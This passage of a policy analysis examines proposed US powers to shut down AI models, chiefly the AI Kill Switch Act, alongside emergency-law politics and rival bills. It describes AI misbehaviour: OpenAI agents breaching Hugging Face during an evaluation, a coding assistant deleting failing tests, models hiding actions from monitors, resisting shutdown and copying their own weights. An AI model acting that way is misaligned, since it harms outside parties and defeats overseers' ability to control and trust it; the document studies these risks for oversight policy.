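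By February 2025, members had introduced 16 of these resolutions, and only one had become law. It ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, and President Biden signed it about a month before he had planned to end the emergency himself. The threat of a vote can also be enough to get a proclamation revoked when a President's own party is divided. The first resolution, in 2005, concerned a proclamation that suspended wage rules for federal contractors after Hurricane Katrina. It never came to a vote on passage, but President George W. Bush revoked the proclamation 14 days after the resolution was introduced, one day before the committee's time ran out.

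Trump declared a national emergency on February 15, 2019, to build a border wall with money that Congress had refused him. The House voted 245–182 to end the emergency and the Senate agreed 59–41, with 12 Republicans in favor. Trump vetoed the resolution the next day. On March 26 the House voted 248–181 to override the veto, 38 votes short of the two-thirds required. Congress passed a second resolution in September, which Trump also vetoed, and the Senate's 53–36 vote to override again fell short of two-thirds. The emergency lasted until Biden revoked it on his first day in office.

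A House majority can also disable the fast track before any vote, and both parties have done so. In 2019, Democrats passed the first border-wall resolution under a rule that disabled the fast track for any later resolution on the same emergency. In 2021, they did the same to block a Republican's resolution on COVID-19, and he introduced an identical one two days later.

In March 2025 House Republicans moved to protect Trump's tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. The House adopted a rule that no day in the rest of that year's session would count as a calendar day for resolutions to end the emergency behind those tariffs, so the 15-day clock could not start. The Senate voted 51–48 in April to end the Canadian emergency, and in October it passed three resolutions against tariffs on Brazil, Canada and most of the world. The House took up none of these resolutions.

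House leaders tried to extend the block in February 2026 and lost by three votes. The next day, February 11, the House voted 219–211 to end the Canadian emergency. Nine days later the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs in *Learning Resources*, before any resolution had reached the President. Trump would almost certainly have vetoed one, and neither chamber had come near the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

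More than 40 national emergencies remain in force, the oldest from 1979, according to *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO. Some members of Congress want emergencies to end by default. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Article One Act* (June 2026), an emergency would lapse unless the President renewed it and both chambers approved the renewal by joint resolution. Either chamber could then end an emergency by doing nothing, so the veto points would work against it. That would be a better check on tariffs than on a shutdown that was still protecting people, because a divided Congress could let a necessary order expire.

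Neither the current act nor this reform would cover many of the powers the government might use against an AI system. The FAA's orders and the June 2026 letter to Anthropic did not depend on a declared national emergency. To cancel such an order, Congress would have to pass an ordinary bill, which has no fast track and normally needs 60 votes in the Senate.

### Where an affected industry can act

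An industry that opposes a shutdown faces different odds depending on which route the government takes.

| Stage | New statute | Emergency order |
|---|---|---|
| Before it binds | Persuade a committee chair, House leaders, 41 senators or the President | Persuade the official, if the company hears of the order in time |
| Once it binds | Sue on constitutional grounds, or ask the President not to enforce it | Sue over the official's authority, or negotiate |
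| To end it | Win repeal through every stage | Persuade the President to revoke it, or win two-thirds of both chambers |

An industry facing a shutdown bill wins if Congress does not act, so it needs only one ally who can block the bill. The stalled RESTRICT Act shows how easily a bill can die without being voted down. TikTok lost in 2024 mainly because the House attached the bill targeting it to legislation that senators were unwilling to delay over TikTok.

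An emergency order reverses this advantage because it stands unless the industry can get someone to act against it. Gold-mine owners in the Second World War had allies in both chambers but could not get their closure order lifted. In 2025, importers failed to get tariff relief from Congress even though a majority of senators sided with them. Small companies such as the toy maker Learning Resources eventually won in court, which took more than a year.

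Going to the executive is often quicker. Anthropic got its models back in 18 days by negotiating, while its customer's lawsuit had barely begun. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months before the administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Access of this kind depends on who holds power, and after the November elections Nvidia was looking for Democratic lobbyists.

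An expiry date gives some of the advantage back to the industry, because a company that dislikes the Defense Production Act's priority and allocation powers can oppose their renewal.

### Congress in December 2026

Those powers expire on December 11, the same day as government funding, surface-transportation programs and parts of the farm law. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), an analysis from late October, predicted that Congress would pass a large year-end package, another short extension or a mix of the two. Congress can use such a package to pass an unrelated measure despite a reluctant committee, as it did when it included the TikTok law in the aid package.

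The annual defense bill is the other likely vehicle, since Congress has passed one for 65 years in a row. This year, however, the Senate failed to get the 60 votes needed to begin debating it, so negotiators have had to work informally from the House's bill and a Senate committee's draft. The AI measures most likely to be attached to it are export controls on chips, not a power to shut down models.

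Representative Ted Lieu's bill to give the Department of Homeland Security such a power was still in committee in late November, four months after he introduced it with a Republican cosponsor. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). Any bill that has not become law by January 3 expires with this Congress and must be reintroduced in the next.

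Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees. A bipartisan caucus of more than two dozen members plans to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions, but it cannot pass measures.

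The new majorities can schedule a shutdown bill, issue subpoenas and pass resolutions to end emergencies. Under current Senate rules, they would still need four Republican senators to bring a contested bill to a vote. They would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override a veto by Trump if every member voted.

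## Shutdown powers proposed for AI and what they could reach

Donald Trump, who could veto any shutdown bill that Congress passed, has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. In his executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, he told agencies to set up the program under which developers may show officials a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. On September 29, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that no court could enforce. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated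 Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

Neither document lets an official stop a model, but officials may be doing so informally. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) claimed in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Outsiders can't easily check this. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism that they had revealed very little about how they test frontier models. Supporters of a shutdown statute can therefore argue that it would limit something the government already does.

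### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on July 23. The bill would require the largest AI companies to keep the means to stop their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. The Secretary would act through the director of the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

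The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) defines a "covered technology" as an AI system whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power at current American cloud prices. A "covered entity" is a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Secretary would have to revise both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. Without revisions, more models would fall below the $100 million threshold as computing got cheaper.

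Also within 90 days, the Secretary would have to require covered companies to be able to stop a model from running, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. They would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. The bill lists four kinds:

- **Sabotage.** Someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
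- **Harm.** The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- **Concealment.** The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- **Loss of control.** The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its safety restrictions or getting hold of its own model weights without permission.

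None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws.

Lieu's office described a power to slow or stop a system that "can cause catastrophic harm" (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026)). The bill's text is narrower, because the Secretary must first determine that a covered incident has occurred. He must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but does not need their agreement. His order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The jailbreak that led to the June export letter would probably not have qualified, because although Amazon's researchers had shown that the model could help an attacker, nobody had reported that it had hurt anyone or acted on its own.

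After an order, the company would have to preserve the model weights, tell users how the order might affect them, and confirm to the Secretary that it had complied. CISA would then check compliance by audit, remote data or inspection, and the Secretary would report to Congress. Within 48 hours, the company could ask the Secretary to reconsider. The request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days, and the order would stay in force throughout. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. That court took four weeks to refuse Anthropic's request to suspend the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, so a developer could not count on quick relief there.

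The bill sets no end date for an order, but an SEC trading suspension ends after ten business days, and a Pennsylvania emergency ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. The Homeland Security Secretary could keep a model shut down indefinitely based on one incident, unless a court intervened.

The maximum penalty is $20 million a day for defying an order and $2 million for other violations. After 25 days of defiance, a company could owe $500 million, which is the least any covered company earns from its models in a year. A developer with revenue in the tens of billions could hold out longer. The Secretary can impose a penalty only after notice and a hearing, so in the first days he would depend on the Attorney General to ask a federal judge for an order.

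A clause near the end of the bill applies to both the emergency power and the routine duties, and could weaken them. A violation does not count if a "technical defect" caused it and the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose off switch failed during an emergency might therefore have a month to repair it without penalty.

### The bill and the Hugging Face breach

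OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days later. The bill is poorly suited to the breach, and its drafters can't have written it with the disclosure in mind, because the copy on Lieu's website is dated July 13.

OpenAI would clearly be a covered entity, since it sells access to large models and earns far more than $500 million from them. It is less clear whether the bill covers the models involved. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. An unreleased model can be a covered technology, because the definition depends only on the cost of computing power. But a company is covered only if it offers "such technology" to others and earned enough from it the year before.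 Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) takes this to mean that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties.

Applying the revenue test to each model separately is a natural reading of the words, but it would have the strange result of usually exempting the newest and most capable models. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025, and the bill would not have reached it until 2027. A judge might prefer to read "such technology" as covering all of a company's large models together, including unreleased ones. Congress could settle the point by adding a few words.

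It is less clear whether the breach was a covered incident. OpenAI said it happened during an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced exploitation, which sounds like structured testing. The Secretary could argue that the test ended when the agents left their controlled environment and attacked another company's computers. The definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, which supports him. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the evaluation was still running and the agents were still following its prompts.

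Even without the testing exclusion, the Secretary would have to fit the breach into one of the four categories. Nobody died, and no public estimate puts the damage near $100 million. Loss of control fits best, because OpenAI had not meant the agents to attack a real company. OpenAI might reply that it had asked for exploitation and got it, and that only the choice of target was unintended. That argument is morally poor but has some chance legally, and an official who had to act the same afternoon would not want to depend on how it was resolved.

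The drafters had a sensible reason for the exclusion. Testers deliberately push models to hide things and resist shutdown so that developers can find these tendencies early. If every test that drew out such behavior were a reportable incident that could trigger an order, companies would have a reason to test less. The exclusion could be limited to tests that affect nobody outside the test. The breach would then have counted as an incident from the moment the agents reached Hugging Face.

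The reporting deadline would still be too late for an attack like this one, which lasted about two and a half days. A company would have 15 days from learning of an incident to report it.

### Two proposals without bill text

On November 19 Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more openness from the largest developers, with civil penalties for violations. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs as promising "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Under that wording, an official could act on a danger alone, whereas the Kill Switch Act requires the official to determine first that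 a covered incident has occurred.

Jacobs's announcement promises due process but doesn't name the official who would hold the power, how quickly an order would take effect, who would review it or when it would end. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text from experts and the committees that would handle it. Whether "immediate" means hours or months could matter more than anything else in the bill, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous long before anyone uses it to do so.

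California's recommendations came out a day earlier, in a report called *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The recommendations, summarized in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would have the state set baseline standards for AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. The summary doesn't specify which official would order a shutdown or what would count as an emergency.

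The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the report with advice from four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who works on legal systems for AI, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. The report only makes recommendations, so the legislature would have to pass a bill to enact them, and Newsom leaves office in January.

In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. In its analysis of the 2025 successor, SB 53, a state Assembly committee stressed that the new bill called only for disclosure about this ability and did not require developers to maintain it. Newsom now wants to require developers to have the ability and to let officials use it.

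### Other bills, and how they differ

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would reach further into AI laboratories than the Kill Switch Act. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Secretary could act before an incident or the model's release.

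Other proposals put the decision somewhere else:

| Proposal | When it applies | Who decides | What it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | After a covered incident | Homeland Security Secretary | Use of a model |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | Development |
| American AI Security Act | Before each covered model's release | National Security Agency (NSA), under Commerce Department rules | Release, until the developer follows the NSA's recommendations |
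| Sanders–Casar bill | Training above 10^25 computing operations | Congress, in the statute itself | Covered systems, until a federal review process is working |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Foreseeable, near-term risk of mass harm | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Release or use |

The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, gives the NSA 30 days to examine a model and allows one 30-day extension. If the government misses the deadline, the developer can generally go ahead. Delay by officials would therefore let a dangerous model proceed, whereas under the Kill Switch Act it would keep a safe model switched off.

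The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause work above a computing threshold one-tenth of the level that triggered President Biden's 2023 reporting rule, and would permanently ban superintelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. It requires no finding about any particular model. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Landes (2026) in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*.

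Anthropic's draft is the most restrictive about when the government may act. It would require a risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer that threatens more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. No other federal agency could suspend a model, according to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The June letter, which the Commerce Secretary sent without asking a judge, would have been unlawful under such a rule, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in making such letters unlawful. Getting a judge's approval first would not necessarily take long, because a federal judge can grant a temporary restraining order within a day, but officials would have to show their evidence before the shutdown instead of after it.

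On November 30 Amodei published a broader outline that included government authority to block models that fail independent safety tests. It also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Casar answered that Congress "must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported.

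These bills also differ on whether California could keep its own shutdown power. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. That wording might still allow a state to order a model switched off, but it might block the reports officials need to decide when to do so. Under a revised summary that Trahan published on November 19, the bill would preempt only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues note that she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Lieu has said he would reject a federal ceiling. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft Senate negotiators discussed in September would have let Washington block unsafe models and would also have overridden state AI laws.

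### Vague triggers

The Kill Switch Act's harm category is fairly precise, since officials can count deaths and estimate damage. The concealment and loss-of-control categories are much looser and don't require harm. Suppose a company's coding assistant deletes a failing test so that its code appears to work. The assistant has arguably pursued a goal its operator did not intend, and may have hidden an action from the system that monitors it. This could happen daily in ordinary use, so the Secretary could probably find a covered incident at most large developers whenever he looked for one.

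The case for loose triggers is that the precise one comes too late, because officials would have to wait for a tenth death before acting on a model that is hiding from its monitors. Supporters can also point to the requirement that an order be proportionate, which should rule out closing a service with hundreds of millions of users over a deleted test. But a court would apply that requirement only after the order was issued, and judges tend to defer to officials on how urgent a danger is.

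A better arrangement would require stronger evidence for stronger remedies. Concealment in a few conversations could justify an inspection or a limit on one feature, while a full halt would require serious harm or strong evidence that such harm was close. The bill already contains most of what this would need. It tells the Secretary, when he writes the rules on companies' technical abilities, to consider a "graduated" scheme that adjusts measures to how severe and immediate the risk is. It doesn't apply that scheme to his own emergency orders, except by using the word "proportionate".

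The early votes that the Cato Institute's essay recommends would also limit the power, but they would have the same drawback as the Article One Act's votes on emergencies. The Kill Switch Act requires only a report to Congress. A milder limit would be for the order to expire automatically after, say, 30 days unless the Secretary renewed it on fresh evidence. A developer could then reopen once it had fixed the problem, without having to persuade Congress, while the Secretary could keep the order in force against a developer that had not.

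### Political misuse and free speech

The President can fire cabinet secretaries at will, and Judge Rita Lin ruled in Anthropic's California case that this administration had punished the company for its public statements. A Homeland Security Secretary who wanted to hurt an AI company could search its incident reports for evidence of concealment. The bill exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom-of-information laws, so journalists and competitors would have trouble telling whether the Secretary had treated similar companies alike.

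The best reply is that the government can already do this with fewer constraints. In June, Commerce closed two models with a confidential letter that described no evidence and carried no ordinary right of review. An order under the Kill Switch Act would at least require a determination and a report to Congress, and could be challenged in court. The reply would be stronger if the bill replaced the older powers, but it leaves export controls and the Defense Production Act untouched, so a Secretary of Commerce who could not meet its conditions could still close a model by letter. Anthropic's draft addresses this, although giving the decision to Commerce alone would leave no second agency to act if Commerce refused.

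Developers would probably argue that a shutdown order suppresses speech. Most of the Kill Switch Act's triggers concern what a system does, such as resisting shutdown or copying its weights, so the government could defend an order without mentioning anything the model wrote. That would put the government in a much better position than the officials who tried to ban TikTok in 2020.

The Secretary's power to have users suspended is harder to defend. He may order any action that companies must be able to take, including suspending an account or user that he identifies as posing a risk of breaking the company's terms of service. AI companies' terms forbid many legal activities, such as some kinds of political campaigning, and after a covered incident the Secretary could name users on those grounds. The order would still have to be proportionate to the incident, but the bill gives only the company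 a right to reconsideration and review. A suspended user would have to bring an ordinary lawsuit, and might not know that the suspension came from the government. Congress could fix this by deleting the reference to terms of service.

### Steps short of a halt

The Kill Switch Act lists measures that officials could use instead of a full shutdown. A company could slow a model down, reduce its computing power, disable a particular capability, or move users to an earlier version or a backup. Supporters describe the act as a power to throttle as well as to kill, and throttling would often be the better choice. If criminals were using a model for cyberattacks, the developer could turn off its ability to run code while other people kept using it for translations and spreadsheets.

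These measures work best when officials know what is wrong. Disabling one capability works only if engineers can separate it from the rest, and the dispute over Fable 5 was largely about whether Anthropic's safeguards could do that. Slowing down a model that is trying to escape would give officials more time but leave the model running. If a system has already hidden its actions from its monitors, officials have little reason to trust a remedy that depends on the same monitors. In that case, a brief full stop followed by a gradual return, the approach the FAA took with the 737-9, is probably safer than starting gently and escalating.

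### What an order could reach

An order under the Kill Switch Act could stop a hosted model as quickly as the June letter stopped Fable 5, and it would cover Americans as well as foreigners.

Cloud companies are a second point of control, but the bill covers only some of them. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes Bedrock, a service through which Amazon's cloud division sells access to AI models. A cloud company that sells access to a large enough model, and earns enough from it, could itself count as a covered entity. The Secretary could then order it to stop even if the developer refused. A cloud company that only rents servers to a developer does not offer the model to anyone, so the bill would give the Secretary no power over it. If a developer ignored an order and ran its models on rented machines, the Secretary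 could use fines and a lawsuit, but would have to ask another official to try the Defense Production Act.

Jayapal's proposal, a framework and not yet a bill, would require AI companies to hold a federal charter, renewed every ten years. Congress itself would grant charters to companies worth $1 billion or more. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release. Officials could then withhold permission, as California's motor vehicle department did when it stopped Cruise's taxis. The plan would also bar a company from owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems, so a cloud provider would have no model of its own to protect when the government asked it to cut off a customer.

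Copies of a model that people have already downloaded are mostly beyond reach. The Kill Switch Act applies to companies that offer a model through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism". A developer that only posts its model weights for download may not meet that description. The Secretary must consider how companies release their weights when he revises the definitions, so he could try to add such developers by rule, which would let him stop further downloads from them. People who already had the file could keep running it, and most of them would earn far too little for the Act to cover them.

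A model hosted abroad is beyond the bill's reach for a different reason. The Secretary could investigate outside the United States where the law allows, but a daily fine would have little effect on a company with no American assets. Congress can more easily control what Americans do with such models. The China FIREWALL Act, which Gottheimer introduced in October with Nick LaLota, a New York Republican, would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices and stop agencies from buying software that depends on them. It would protect the government's own systems but would not stop an attacker from using a downloaded copy of the same model.

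The worst case for any of these powers is a model that copies itself. The Kill Switch Act treats a system's unauthorized access to its own weights as a loss of control, so the Secretary could act at the first sign of an escape. If the weights had already left the developer's computers, an order to the developer would stop only the copy it still had. Officials would then have to find an unknown number of copies on machines whose owners might not know about them. A rule requiring companies to report attempted access within hours would help more than a larger fine.

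### Testing the switch

The text of the Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down their systems, but not to prove it in advance. CISA would check after an emergency order, once the company had confirmed that it had complied. The agency would also publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days. The Secretary could require testing in his rules, but the bill does not oblige him to. California's proposal is better on this point because it calls for "verified" containment procedures and independent checks throughout a model's life.

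In June Anthropic managed a complete shutdown but not a selective one, so drills should also cover partial measures. A useful test would ask a company to suspend one pattern of use across all its customers, or to stop several hundred agents working at once, and then measure how long this took and what kept running. If a model might resist, testers would also have to try shutting it down while it had a task it could complete only by staying on. The bill's testing exclusion helps, because a problem found in such a drill would not count as a covered incident.

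CISA would need people who can judge the results. Gottheimer said in November that Congress should make sure the agency has enough staff, technology and money for its existing work helping to defend power grids, water systems and hospitals. He also argued that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers.

### Services that depend on the model

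TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) noted that the Kill Switch Act raised continuity questions for businesses that build on a model, since an order could take away a system they rely on with little or no warning. The bill requires the developer to notify users "to the extent practicable" after an order. It also directs the Secretary, when he writes the rules, to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and the option of moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version.

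Because the bill regulates only AI companies, it couldn't make a hospital or a bank keep its own backup. A developer's earlier model is a convenient substitute, but it may share the fault that led to the order. Moving everyone to a competitor would work only if the competitor had enough spare computing power. Developers often don't know what their customers use a model for, so an official deciding whether to stop one would have to guess how much harm the shutdown would do. The FAA would have the same problem if it grounded an aircraft without a list of the airlines that flew it.

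Regulators could reduce the guesswork by asking large customers in health care, energy and emergency services to register the models they depend on and say how long they could manage without them. A shutdown order could then exempt those customers by name for a few days, as Commerce exempted a list of organizations in June, or give them time to switch. In California, the Office of Emergency Services, which the Government Operations Agency consulted on its report, would be a natural place to keep the registry. Compiling it would take months, so it would have to be done before an emergency.
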